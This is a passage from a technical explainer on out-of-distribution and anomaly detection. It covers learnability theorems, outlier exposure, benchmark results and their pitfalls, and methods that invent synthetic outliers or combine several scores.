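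Fang and colleagues prove that, even without overlap, detection is not learnable for a broad class of models with finite *VC dimension*, a standard limit on how many arbitrary patterns a model can fit. Neural networks of a fixed size usually satisfy this limit, and satisfying it is normally enough to make ordinary classification learnable. Fang and colleagues also prove a similar result for AUROC, so the difficulty isn't only in choosing a threshold.

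*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) strengthens this result. It shows that disjoint normal and anomalous regions aren't sufficient even when there is no limit on the model and the number of examples needed can depend on the particular data.

As a rough illustration, suppose genuine products can have any of a million serial numbers except one, which appears on every fake. After 1,000 genuine examples, at least 999,000 numbers remain unseen, and only one of them belongs to the fakes. A detector that accepts unseen numbers misses every fake, while one that flags them raises a false alarm on about 99.9% of genuine products. Enough genuine examples would reveal the missing number, but a continuous measurement has infinitely many possible values, so no finite sample would reveal which one is missing.

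Garov and Chaudhuri also give a lower bound on error. If anomalies make up a share α of cases, every algorithm has an expected error of at least α(1 − α) in some situation without overlap. With 10% anomalies, the bound is 9%, while a detector that accepts everything has an error of 10%.

Stronger assumptions make detection possible, and each leads to a particular kind of detector:

| Assumption, in addition to no overlap | Detector | Can developers fix the sample size in advance? |
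|---|---|---|
| Anomalies are more than a known distance from normal data | Accept anything within that distance of a training example | Yes, if they know a limit on how widely normal data spread |
| The density of anomalies is smooth, to a known degree | Accept only small neighbourhoods of training examples | Yes, under the same condition |
| The density of normal data is smooth, to a known degree | Accept regions where the estimated density is high enough | Yes, under the same condition |
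| The normal region is convex (without dents or holes) and the data have a density | Accept everything in the smallest convex region around the training examples | No |

If every anomaly lies more than some minimum distance from every normal example, a detector that accepts only points within that distance of a known normal example never accepts an anomaly. Its only errors are false alarms in parts of the normal region it hasn't seen yet, and these become rarer as it sees more normal examples.

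Smoothness works in a similar way. The density of anomalies is zero throughout the normal region, so if it can't rise suddenly, it must stay low just outside. Small neighbourhoods around normal examples therefore contain few anomalies. If the normal density is smooth instead, it must fall towards zero near any anomalies, so regions where normal data are common must be some distance from anomalies.

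Even if the normal region is convex, a detector can fail to recognize new normal data when that data has no density. Garov and Chaudhuri describe a disc with almost all of its normal data on the rim. The smallest convex region around any finite sample touches the rim only at the sampled points, so a detector that uses this region flags nearly every new normal example.

These guarantees may require impractical amounts of data. Dividing the ranges of ten measurements into ten intervals each gives ten billion cells, and a small colour photograph contains thousands of measurements. Real photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images, which makes the problem easier, but the theorems don't establish how much easier.

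Fang and colleagues also show that, with finitely many possible inputs and no overlap between normal data and anomalies, detection of a single normal class is learnable only when the model is flexible enough to represent almost any division of those inputs into normal and anomalous. With finitely many possible distributions of normal data, learnability requires that a single detector can do nearly as well as possible on the normal data and on every kind of anomaly that could accompany them. The bell curves in the earlier table don't meet this condition, because accepting everything is best for the normal data and flagging everything is best for the anomalies.

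### What training outliers add

The learnability theorems assume that no outliers are available during training. *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) formalizes outlier exposure with separate distributions for the auxiliary outliers and the real outliers. Training reduces the loss on the auxiliary outliers, and developers hope that the loss on the real outliers falls too.

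*Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)* bounds the error that remains. Some terms in the bound shrink with better training or more data, but one doesn't. That term is the most a detector can disagree with the ideal detector on the cases it will be used on, even when it does as well as possible on the normal data and the training outliers.

In the shop's case, a machine that checks only the paper and one that checks every feature of the bill both classify genuine bills and photocopies perfectly. Only the second rejects a bleached bill, and training on more photocopies won't determine which machine results. Training on bleached bills would, because the machine that checks only the paper would misclassify them.

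The proof assumes that the auxiliary outliers are a subset of the outliers that will occur in use. Magazine pages and random web photographs often don't satisfy this, because nobody expects them to occur in use. A detector could then be perfect on the real anomalies while doing badly on the training outliers, and the argument that more variety lowers the bound no longer holds.

### Why benchmarks can still go well

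The impossibility theorems concern guarantees over a collection of situations, including ones designed to defeat the algorithm. A benchmark contains only a few datasets, and a detector can do well on them without any guarantee for other situations. Fang and colleagues note that detection is learnable for images when the anomalies clearly differ from normal images in both subject and style. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods succeed because benchmark data have helpful properties such as separation, possibly in a network's features rather than the image pixels. They leave testing this explanation to future work.

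Good results on a benchmark are therefore evidence that its outliers are separate enough from the normal data for that detector. The results carry over to an unforeseen anomaly only if it is also separate enough. The positive theorems have the same weakness, because to use them a developer would have to know a minimum distance, or a degree of smoothness, that holds for anomalies nobody has seen. Forgers also have an incentive to make that distance as small as they can.

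### Does outlier exposure answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues object that outlier exposure still measures uncertainty about an input's class. They want detectors to estimate the probability that the input comes from a different distribution instead.

The formula for s3, which Bitterwolf and colleagues published three years before Li and colleagues' paper, partly answers this objection. A classifier trained with outlier exposure estimates p(i|x) even though it has no class for outliers, and its largest class probability depends on that estimate. The objection still partly holds because s3, unlike s1, mixes this estimate with uncertainty about the class. That is why the coin looks like a poker chip, and why a hard-to-classify normal image can rank below a likely outlier.

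The detector still depends on its training outliers, as one of Li and colleagues' experiments shows. They trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an extra "unseen" class. The network put bottles and cans in the extra class, since they resemble cups. It did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups or skyscrapers. We would expect this from the density ratio, because the network compares an input only with the normal data and the training outliers.

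Zhang and Wischik, in their earlier defence of the ratio, agree with Li and colleagues that plain density is inadequate and that the normal data should be compared with some other distribution. Zhang and Wischik leave open how to choose a proxy that works for many kinds of anomaly, whereas Li and colleagues doubt that a suitable choice exists in many applications, such as self-driving cars, where the unexpected is different each time.

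They also warn that outlier exposure trains a classifier to be unsure about a wide range of inputs, which may include familiar objects in an unfamiliar form, such as noisy photographs. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, it improved detection of most new kinds of object, except handwritten digits, but lowered accuracy on altered images of familiar objects by over 10%. Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images also fell, although Bitterwolf and colleagues, who used different outliers and training, saw almost no change (95.06% compared with 95.16%). For a system that should keep working in bad weather or with a new camera, flagging every unfamiliar image could be worse than misclassifying some of them.

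## How well do detectors do on held-out types in benchmarks?

Theory can't guarantee that a detector will catch unforeseen anomalies, so researchers test detectors on held-out types. On images, a detector can catch nearly every example of one held-out type and miss most of another.

### One detector, opposite results

Bitterwolf and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 classifiers with outlier exposure, using OpenImages, a large collection of varied photographs, as the outliers. The table compares them with ordinary classifiers trained without outliers. It gives the miss rate at 5% false alarms:

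| Test outliers | CIFAR-10 normal, without exposure | With | CIFAR-100 normal, without exposure | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New OpenImages pictures | 63.7% | 3.5% | 80.8% | 1.3% |
| Classrooms | 50.0% | 0.0% | 78.3% | 0.0% |
| Faces | 76.0% | 0.5% | not tested | not tested |
| Uniform noise | 17.5% | 0.0% | 22.6% | 0.7% |
| Smooth noise | 65.8% | 0.0% | 71.0% | 0.1% |
| House numbers | 47.9% | 9.6% | 75.5% | 47.4% |
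| Tiny Images | 53.4% | 42.3% | 77.4% | 77.4% |
| The other CIFAR dataset | 60.4% | 54.1% | 80.6% | 84.6% |

The OpenImages pictures are new examples of a known type, and outlier exposure made nearly all of them detectable. It barely helped the CIFAR-10 classifier detect CIFAR-100 pictures, and it made the CIFAR-100 classifier slightly worse at detecting CIFAR-10 pictures. Chance differences between training runs don't explain these results. Over five runs with CIFAR-10 as normal data, the miss rate on CIFAR-100 averaged 54.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points.

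One likely reason is that both CIFAR datasets are subsets of Tiny Images, so they share incidental properties that OpenImages lacks. A separate plain classifier, trained only to tell CIFAR-10 from OpenImages, missed almost no new OpenImages pictures but missed 83.8% of CIFAR-100 pictures, more than the ordinary classifier did. With CIFAR-100 as normal data, the same kind of classifier had an AUROC of 0.501 on CIFAR-10, which is chance. These classifiers may have learned to recognize which collection a picture came from. Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that resizing the two training sets by different methods can cause this, so that the classifier separates them perfectly but fails on every other dataset.

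Using Tiny Images as the training outliers reduced the CIFAR-10 classifier's miss rate on CIFAR-100 to 26.1%. The researchers attribute the better results to the datasets' common source. With the same training outliers, the CIFAR-100 classifier still missed 79.8% of CIFAR-10.

They also repeated Lee and colleagues' experiment of training with house numbers as the only outliers. With CIFAR-10 as normal data, outlier exposure missed 0.03% of new house numbers. Its average miss rate on seven other types was 63.7%, hardly better than the 66.4% of a classifier trained without outliers. Among these types, misses fell from 62.6% to 41.3% on smooth noise but rose from 75.7% to 92.0% on uniform noise. A classifier with a background class, scored by the probability of that class, missed 0.5% of smooth noise and all of the uniform noise. House numbers are smooth images, which may be why training on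 them helped with smooth noise but not with uniform noise.

### Near and far outliers in OpenOOD

To make results comparable, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, fixed the datasets for each stage of training and testing:

| Normal data | Training outliers | Near test outliers | Far test outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TIN-597 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | Digits, house numbers, textures, scenes |
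| CIFAR-100 | TIN-597 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | Digits, house numbers, textures, scenes |
| ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-800 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, textures, OpenImage-O |
| ImageNet-1K | None | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, textures, OpenImage-O |

TIN-597 and ImageNet-800 are sets of ImageNet categories that don't appear among the test outliers. For CIFAR, the researchers sorted test outliers into near and far by what the images show. For ImageNet, they sorted them by how well existing detectors did, so "near" there means hard to detect. The benchmark also has a version in which the normal test data include altered pictures of known classes, such as blurred dogs, which a detector should accept as normal. Every method they tried did poorly on this version.

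Outlier exposure ranks first on near outliers in Wizwand's compiled leaderboard *near ood detection*, with an AUROC of 0.948 on CIFAR-10 and an average of 0.893 over CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200. G-ODIN, which doesn't train on outliers, ranks first on far outliers in Wizwand's *far ood detection*, with an average of 0.912.

This looks like the reverse of Bitterwolf and colleagues' result, in which near outliers were the problem. The training outliers probably explain the difference. OpenOOD's training outliers are pictures of objects, like most of its near test outliers, while its far test outliers include digits and textures. "Near" and "far" describe distance from the normal data, but the performance of a detector trained on outliers also depends on how closely the test outliers resemble the training outliers.

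Small differences on these leaderboards mean little. *BootOOD* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that trains without real outliers and has near-outlier AUROCs of 0.924 on CIFAR-10, 0.831 on CIFAR-100 and 0.842 on ImageNet-200. The paper reports that this method beats outlier exposure on CIFAR-100. But Wizwand lists no method above 0.853 on ImageNet-200, so Wizwand's average for outlier exposure implies at least 0.878 on CIFAR-100, which is higher than BootOOD's 0.831. Differences in how the researchers trained outlier exposure could explain the conflict.

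### Larger images and a new method

Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) found that outlier exposure was nearly perfect on standard small-image tests but did poorly on ImageNet (*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*). They attribute much of its earlier success to training outliers that overlapped with the test outliers in the network's feature space. They had difficulty finding training outliers for ImageNet that reflect the range of things that might differ from such a varied dataset.

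More recent results are similar. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* compares methods on ImageNet-1K, with training outliers from ImageNet-21K-P, a much larger set of categories. At 5% false alarms, ordinary outlier exposure missed 61.9% of test outliers on average. Mahalanobis++, which uses no training outliers and measures distance in feature space after rescaling the features, missed 49.5%. Outlier exposure missed more even though its network classified normal images more accurately (75.9% compared with 68.7%).

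The paper's own method, RecOE, works on the network's features instead of its class probabilities:

1. Rescale each image's feature vector to length 1.
2. Learn one low-dimensional subspace that captures most of the variation among normal images, and another that does the same for the training outliers. Training also adjusts the network to keep the two apart.
3. For a new image, measure how much of the feature vector each subspace fails to reproduce. This is the squared distance between the vector, measured from that subspace's centre, and its projection onto the subspace.
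4. Subtract the error in the normal subspace from the error in the outlier subspace. A high score means the image looks normal.

For example, an image with an error of 0.2 in the normal subspace and 0.9 in the outlier subspace scores 0.7. An image like the training outliers might have the errors reversed and score −0.7. An anomaly that fits neither subspace could have an error of 0.9 in both and score 0, so whether it is flagged depends on the threshold.

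RecOE's average miss rate was 36.3%, much the best in the comparison, but its results by type are almost the opposite of those for Mahalanobis++:

| Test outliers | Mahalanobis++ | RecOE |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 50.2% | 7.9% |
| Scenes from SUN | 66.2% | 30.7% |
| Scenes from Places | 76.1% | 51.7% |
| Textures | 5.7% | 55.1% |

In a separate comparison of near and far outliers, RecOE missed 41.2% of the near outliers, while Mahalanobis++ missed 71.2%. RecOE was slightly worse on far outliers, missing 31.5% against 27.9%. Someone who expects anomalies like the textures would therefore do better with the method that has the worse average, but when anomalies are unforeseen, nobody knows which of these results will apply.

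### Diseased leaves, cars and flowers

Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, tested detectors on a more practical task. The normal data were 15,675 photographs of apple leaves, either healthy or with one of four diseases. The training outliers were 1,600 images from ImageNet-O, a set of pictures chosen because they fool ImageNet classifiers. The test outliers were cars, textures and flowers. These are the AUROCs:

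| Method | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 0.482 | 0.775 | 0.415 |
| Separate yes-or-no output for each class, no outliers | 0.751 | 0.844 | 0.794 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.873 | 0.933 | 0.826 |
| Energy-based training | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.952 |
| Extra class for outliers | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

Shah treats the extra class as an approximate upper bound because it requires labelled outliers from the start of training, but outlier exposure and energy-based training used the same 1,600 images. Those two methods made small adjustments to a finished leaf classifier, while the network with the extra class was retrained from ImageNet weights and had separate yes-or-no outputs. Any of these differences could have produced the gap. Hendrycks and colleagues had found that an extra class did worse than outlier exposure, so the leaf results don't settle which is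 better in general.

Apple leaves, like house numbers, are also a narrow category, so a varied set of photographs may be enough to teach a network what isn't a leaf. Cars were about as hard to detect as flowers for most of the methods, even though a person would call cars the farther outliers. The ordinary classifier did no better than chance on them.

### How a benchmark can flatter a detector

The most direct problem is overlap between training and test outliers. In the first version of OpenOOD, some categories appeared in both, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this turned the task into ordinary classification of known types. Training and test outliers can also share types when they come from different datasets. In another experiment, Bitterwolf and colleagues used nine groups of animals as normal data and the remaining ImageNet classes as training outliers. Outlier exposure cut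 the miss rate from 50.2% to 0.2% on a dataset of aircraft and from 73.2% to 0.04% on a dataset of cars, but only from 60.1% to 21.1% on flowers. ImageNet has several classes of aircraft and cars but very few of flowers, so the detector had already trained on other pictures of aircraft and cars.

The same doubt applies to RecOE. Its training outliers include many plants, and it did best on iNaturalist, which consists of plant photographs. The paper doesn't name its near test outliers. If they include SSB-hard, whose 980 categories come from the full ImageNet collection, RecOE may have trained on some of the same categories. When the paper instead used 100 ImageNet classes as normal data and 800 others as outliers, RecOE's advantage over ordinary outlier exposure shrank. RecOE missed 63.6% of test outliers, compared with 69.2% for ordinary outlier exposure, but its AUROC was lower (0.808 compared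 with 0.858).

Pre-training can also expose a detector to a held-out type. The leaf detectors all started from a network trained on ImageNet, which includes several kinds of car, so the network had already learned features for recognizing cars. Shah found that the network's features carried useful information before any training on outliers. In the ordinary leaf classifier, distance to the five nearest training images gave an AUROC of 0.81 on flowers, far better than the classifier's confidence. It is hard to name an everyday object that would be new to a model pre-trained as broadly as CLIP. Holding a type out of the detector's training may then test only whether the detector can use features the model has already learned. That is useful in practice, but it isn't evidence about a type that was also missing from pre-training.

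Tuning is a third source of inflated scores. Zhang and colleagues list several earlier methods, including ODIN and OpenGAN, whose developers chose settings using test outliers. OpenOOD provides separate outliers for tuning, in categories that the test doesn't use. But for CIFAR, these come from 20 classes of Tiny ImageNet, and the rest of Tiny ImageNet is a test set, so the tuning and test outliers are not wholly unrelated.

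The choice of score alone can determine the result. With BootOOD, scoring by the length of the feature vector gave an AUROC of 0.924 on near outliers for CIFAR-10 but 0.431, worse than chance, for CIFAR-100. Wang, Qin and colleagues used a different score for each of their three normal datasets. They report choosing each score using only normal validation images, but normal images alone provide little evidence of which score will separate them from outliers.

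Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, measured how much such choices can matter. Each of their experiments used one dataset as normal, a second for fitting the detector, and a third as the test outliers. Half of the test cases were normal, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. A plain classifier was almost perfect when the test outliers came from the dataset used to fit it, but its accuracy averaged 68% over 308 combinations in which they came from a third dataset. Methods with less freedom to fit the known outliers lost less accuracy, but even ODIN, the best on larger images, averaged below 80%.

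### What leaving types out can prove

Suppose that a detector catches all eight held-out types in a benchmark, the number Hendrycks and colleagues used for CIFAR-10. "Catching" a type needs a definition, such as missing fewer than 10% of its examples. Let p be the chance that the detector fails on a new type. If the types are independent draws from one pool, the chance of catching all eight is

(1 − p)⁸.

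This equals 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/8), or 0.31. Eight successes out of eight therefore give a 95% upper bound of 31% on the chance of failing on the next type. More held-out types lower the bound slowly:

| Held-out types, all caught | 95% upper bound on the chance of missing the next |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

One failure among the eight types raises the bound from 31% to 47%. Testing 10,000 images of each type instead of 100 gives a better estimate of the miss rate on that type but doesn't change the bound, because there are still only eight types.

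By the 10% standard, outlier exposure with OpenImages caught five of the seven held-out types in Bitterwolf and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test. The corresponding upper bound on the share of types missed is 66%, which is optimistic because the seven types aren't independent. Two are noise, and two come from the same web collection. If a detector caught all of eight independent types, the bound would be 31%, but if those types formed three groups that were each caught or missed as a whole, it would be 63%.

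The calculation also assumes that the next type is drawn at random from the same pool as the others. Benchmark types are mostly datasets that researchers could easily download, so they don't show what a new camera, disease or fraud will produce. The bound also doesn't apply to a forger who keeps trying until a bill gets through, because the forger isn't drawing at random. Even without this assumption, one held-out type that the detector misses proves that the detector has a gap.

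## Can invented outliers or combined scores cover what the known anomalies miss?

Developers can invent outliers and hope that some resemble anomaly types nobody has thought of. They can also score several kinds of evidence separately and combine the scores, so that the known anomalies don't determine the whole result. Both methods have improved detection of many held-out types but have sometimes made detection worse.

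### Random points in empty space

The simplest outlier to invent is a random point. Lau and colleagues draw points evenly from the whole range of possible inputs, add them to the labelled anomalies, and train a plain classifier to separate normal data from both. If a share s of the training anomalies is real, the density of the training anomalies becomes

s · p(x|known anomalies) + (1 − s) · u,

where u is the constant density of the random points. This density never falls to zero, so the density ratio can't become enormous where normal data are rare.

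In the earlier example, a blood pressure of 70 looked healthier than one of 120 because high readings were the only known anomalies. Suppose random readings between 40 and 240 now make up half of the training anomalies. A reading of 120 is about 16 times as probable among healthy patients as among the training anomalies, while a reading of 70 is about 17,000 times as probable among the training anomalies as among healthy patients. The classifier can now flag both very low and very high readings.

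Random points also make the classifier easier to learn. If normal data and known anomalies touch without overlapping, the ideal output jumps at the border, and a continuous network can't reproduce a jump exactly. Lau and colleagues show that random points can smooth out the jump. They prove that the classifier's error then approaches the lowest possible error as the amount of training data grows. But this is the error on a mixture of known anomalies and random points, so the proof doesn't cover an unforeseen type with a different distribution. The guarantee also weakens quickly as the number of measurements per input increases. With ten measurements and both of the theorem's regularity constants set to 1, halving the bound takes about 90 times as many examples.

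On records of network traffic, random points greatly improved the plain classifier's detection of two new kinds of attack. The table gives the AUPR:

| Attack type | Random scoring | Known attack only | Plus random points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooding a server (new) | 0.431 | 0.345 | 0.793 |
| Probing for weaknesses (new) | 0.197 | 0.180 | 0.649 |
| Remote access (new) | 0.218 | 0.543 | 0.609 |
| Gaining extra privileges (known) | 0.007 | 0.609 | 0.486 |

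Across all five datasets, the random points helped on 19 of 24 new categories. Network traffic needed very few of them. One random point per thousand real training examples raised the AUPR on flooding to 0.744, while 20 random points per real example lowered the AUPR on the known attack to 0.298. The random points helped Deep SAD, which already learns a compact normal region, on only 9 of the 24 new categories.

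The space of possible photographs is far too large for random points to fill, and Hendrycks and colleagues had found that noisy images made poor outliers. Lau and colleagues therefore converted images to feature vectors before adding random points.

### Virtual outliers at the edge of feature space

Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *VOS*, also invent outliers in feature space, but place them near the normal data. VOS stands for "virtual outlier synthesis". It works during the training of a classifier or of an object detector, which finds and names objects within a photograph:

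1. For each class, keep the feature vectors of 1,000 objects from just before the network's last layer. Calculate the mean for each class and one covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary together, for all classes.
2. Treat each class as a bell curve in many dimensions with that mean and covariance. Draw 10,000 random points from it and keep the least probable one as a virtual outlier.
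3. Pass the virtual outlier through the last layer to get its logits, and compute its *energy*, −log Σ exp(logit). Energy is high when no class has a high logit. For example, logits of 10, 0 and 0 give an energy of about −10, while 1, 1 and 0 give −1.9.
4. Train a small additional network to tell normal objects from virtual outliers by their energy, while the main network continues to learn its usual task.
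5. In use, flag an object if the additional network gives it a low probability of being normal.

The least probable of 10,000 points may still be quite close to the normal data. If a class followed a bell curve exactly and had 500 features, a typical normal object would lie about 22.4 standard deviations from the mean, and the virtual outlier about 25. Training on these outliers therefore gives the network a tight boundary around each class.

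A virtual outlier has no underlying image, so its loss can change how the last layer treats a combination of features, but it can't directly train the earlier layers to detect something they miss.

Du and colleagues tested VOS on street scenes, where an ordinary detector can confidently label a moose as a familiar object. The normal data were ten kinds of object, such as cars and traffic signs. With 5% false alarms, VOS missed 44.3% of unfamiliar objects in one collection of photographs, compared with 60.1% for the energy score of an ordinary detector. On a second collection, VOS missed 35.5%, compared with 55.0% for the energy score. The detector trained with VOS found familiar objects about as well as the ordinary one.

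They also compared ways of inventing outliers, this time with 20 everyday kinds of object as normal data:

| Training outliers | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None, scored by energy | 0.837 |
| Blends of normal objects | 0.612 to 0.640 |
| Normal features with fixed noise added | 0.680 |
| Image regions the detector had rejected | 0.635 to 0.773 |
| Pictures from a generator network | 0.837 |
| Random noise in feature space | 0.860 |
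| Virtual outliers | 0.887 |
| Real photographs, with outlier exposure | 0.902 |

Several kinds of invented outliers gave much worse results than using no outliers at all. Du and colleagues think the rejected regions failed because they were too similar to normal objects. Pure noise in feature space did nearly as well as VOS, so only part of the benefit came from placing the outliers carefully. Real photographs used as outliers did slightly better than VOS.

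### Following the shape of the normal data

In *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026) object that real classes don't form neat bell curves in feature space. Their method, GCOS, finds directions in which the normal data hardly vary. For example, if long leaves are always wide and short leaves always narrow, a long, narrow leaf is unusual even though its length and width are each ordinary.

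GCOS invents outliers by starting at the centre of a class and moving along the directions in which the features vary least, which are those left after removing the main directions that account for about 90% of the variance. It uses held-out normal examples to calibrate how far to move. An invented outlier must be more unusual than 95% of these examples, so that it can be distinguished from normal data, but not more unusual than 99%, so that it isn't too easy to detect.

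Karzanov and Detyniecki also tested two methods that generate outlier images with a diffusion model, which turns noise into an image in small steps. Dream-OOD slightly alters the numerical representation of a class's text description, then generates an image from the result. NCIS replaces this alteration with a learned model of how the normal data vary. Because these outliers are images, they pass through the whole network and can train its early layers too, but generating them takes much more computation.

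The tests used anomalies from the same field as the normal data. They were digits in the wrong colour, unfamiliar dog breeds, defective products, and eye diseases missing from training. These are the AUROCs:

| Method | Digits | Dogs | Defects | Eye diseases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No invented outliers | 0.856 | 0.884 | 0.949 | 0.697 |
| VOS | 0.947 | 0.993 | 0.804 | 0.705 |
| Dream-OOD | 0.960 | 0.790 | 0.947 | 0.734 |
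| NCIS | 0.967 | 0.994 | 0.965 | 0.753 |
| GCOS | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.956 | 0.792 |

GCOS had the best average, 0.935. Its success on the digits fits its design, because colour and shape always went together in the normal data, and a digit in the wrong colour breaks that pattern. On eye diseases, it still missed 73% of anomalies at a 5% false-alarm rate. VOS raised the miss rate on defects from 27.7% to 70.8%. Dream-OOD lowered the AUROC on dogs, although the miss rate stayed at 80%. A developer without examples of the anomalies could not have directly discovered either problem.

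Developers could also ask a language model to name things outside the normal classes, then generate pictures of them or use a model like CLIP to compare each input with the names. This could extend the training outliers to many familiar objects that the developers forgot. It would help less with a new defect that has no name, or with a forged bill that fits the same description as a genuine one.

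### The invented anomalies have to match the real ones

In *Data Augmentation is a Hyperparameter*, Yoo, Zhao and Akoglu (2022) tested whether the success of invented anomalies depends on how closely they resemble the real ones. They made anomalies by altering normal images, for example by rotating them, changing their colours or cutting out a patch. They trained three kinds of detector on 420 tasks. In 60 of these, they made the test anomalies themselves, so they knew exactly how well the training anomalies matched. The other 360 used different classes of object as anomalies.

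Performance depended largely on whether the alterations used in training matched the test anomalies. When the test anomalies were flipped images, a detector trained on flipped images had an AUROC of 0.98, while one trained on images with missing patches had 0.67. When the test anomalies had inverted colours, training on colour changes helped Deep SAD a great deal, but training on several other alterations made it perform worse than a detector trained on normal images alone.

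An alteration that works well for one task can work poorly for another. Yoo and colleagues cite earlier work in which rotation was better than pixel-level changes at teaching a detector to recognize new kinds of object. On industrial defects, however, rotation gave an average AUROC of 0.731, compared with 0.909 for cutting out a piece of an image and pasting it elsewhere. A pasted patch resembles a scratch or a stain because it changes only a small area of the image.

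Invented anomalies can also improve detection of some anomaly types while worsening detection of others, as Ye and colleagues found for real anomalies. When airplanes were the normal data, adding rotated airplanes as invented anomalies raised Deep SAD's average AUROC. Deep SAD got better at detecting birds, frogs and deer but worse at detecting cars and trucks, which had been easier to detect without the invented anomalies.

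Yoo and colleagues criticize researchers for choosing different invented or borrowed outliers for different test sets, because this makes the methods look more general than they are. *Self-Tuning Self-Supervised Image Anomaly Detection* (2023) instead tunes the alterations used to create outliers, using unlabelled data that contain both normal and anomalous examples. This needs no labels, but it can match only the anomaly types already present in those data.

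### Four separate scores

Ding, Pang and Shen (2022), in *Catching Both Gray and Black Swans*, combine known and invented anomalies without treating them as one group. Their network, DRA, first turns an image into a grid of feature vectors, one for each small area. Four separate parts, or *heads*, then score the grid:

- The **seen head** trains on normal images and the known anomalies. It scores each area and averages the highest 10% of scores, so a small defect can make the whole image suspicious.
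- The **pseudo head** works in the same way but trains on invented anomalies. For most datasets, Ding and colleagues made these by copying a rectangle from a normal image, changing its colours and pasting it elsewhere in the image.
- The **residual head** subtracts the image's features from the average features of five normal images, and scores the difference.
- The **normality head** averages the whole grid and learns what normal images have in common.

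The final anomaly score is the sum of the first three scores minus the normality score. Ding and colleagues designed the pseudo and residual heads to catch anomalies that look nothing like the known ones.

In their hardest test, the network got ten labelled examples, all from one anomaly type. They removed that type from the test, so every test anomaly was of a held-out type, and repeated the experiment with each type as the known one. These are the average AUROCs, with KDAD, a detector trained only on normal data, for comparison:

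| Images | KDAD | Seen head only | Seen and pseudo heads | All four heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet | 0.779 | 0.788 | 0.824 | 0.935 |
| Woven fabric | 0.580 | 0.687 | 0.706 | 0.733 |
| Solar cells | 0.737 | 0.696 | 0.739 | 0.766 |
| Digestive tract | 0.403 | 0.806 | 0.730 | 0.844 |

The full network was best on all four, but adding the pseudo head alone lowered the AUROC on the digestive tract. Ding and colleagues suggest that the invented anomalies didn't match the real ones. The averages also don't show that the full network did worse than KDAD on one of the two solar-cell anomaly types after training on the other, with an AUROC of 0.731 against 0.796.

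The source of the invented anomalies made a large difference. On carpets, pasted rectangles gave an AUROC of 0.935, while images from a glaucoma dataset gave 0.779. On digestive tract images, the glaucoma images gave 0.844 and the pasted rectangles 0.751, worse than the seen head alone. Ding and colleagues used the glaucoma images for medical data and the rectangles for everything else. Yoo and colleagues cite this choice as an example of fitting the outliers to the test.

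### Practising on simulated new types

Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Anomaly Heterogeneity Learning for Open-set Supervised Anomaly Detection*, try to simulate unseen anomalies while training a detector. They divide the normal images into three groups by feature similarity, then build seven small datasets, each containing two of the groups, some known anomalies and some invented ones.

Each small dataset has a training half and a validation half, with different groups of normal images and, when there are enough examples, different known anomalies. The invented anomalies in the two halves also come from different methods, so a detector that learns the signs of one method won't automatically recognize anomalies from the other. Seven base models train on the training halves. Their errors on the validation halves then update a single shared model, with more weight on base models that seem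 to generalize well. The next round starts from the shared model, which is the only one used at the end.

Zhu and colleagues applied this training to DRA and repeated the test with one known type. The AUROC rose on all six datasets, but not by much:

| Images | DRA | With simulated new types |
|---|---|---|
| Carpet | 0.940 | 0.949 |
| Metal nuts | 0.968 | 0.971 |
| Woven fabric | 0.733 | 0.747 |
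| Solar cells | 0.771 | 0.788 |
| Mars surface | 0.704 | 0.721 |
| Digestive tract | 0.822 | 0.854 |

The practice types all come from the same few known anomalies and three ways of altering images. Learning to transfer from one alteration to another may help the detector recognize a new stain or scratch, but it gives the detector no example of a defect that leaves the image's local appearance unchanged, such as a correct part in the wrong place.

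Better modelling of normal data can help more than invented outliers or combined scores. In an easier test, where the ten known anomalies were drawn at random from all types, Zhu and colleagues compared their method with PatchCore, which trains only on normal data. PatchCore did better on images of manufactured products (AUROC 0.992 compared with 0.970) and solar cells (0.916 compared with 0.850), but failed on images of the digestive tract (0.494 compared with 0.880). KDAD is therefore a weak baseline for some of the datasets in Ding and colleagues' test.

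### What adding scores can and can't do

Bitterwolf and colleagues' score s2 multiplies two probabilities, while DRA adds and subtracts scores. A detector can also raise an alarm whenever any one score is high enough. The best way to combine scores depends on how many of them respond to the anomaly.

Suppose that a detector has four independent scores, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on normal data, and that higher always means more anomalous. An anomaly raises the mean of some scores without changing their spread. With false alarms fixed at 5% overall, the shares of anomalies caught are:

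| Effect of the anomaly | Best single score | Sum of all four | Alarm if any score is high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises one score by 3 | 91% | 44% | 79% |
| Raises all four by 1.5 | 44% | 91% | 65% |
| Raises none | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Adding the four scores works well when each contains a little evidence of the anomaly. When only one does, the other three add noise, and the sum does much worse than that score alone. Nobody can choose the best single score for an unforeseen anomaly, so raising an alarm when any score is high may be a reasonable compromise. But each additional score adds false alarms, so the thresholds have to rise to keep the total false-alarm rate at 5%.

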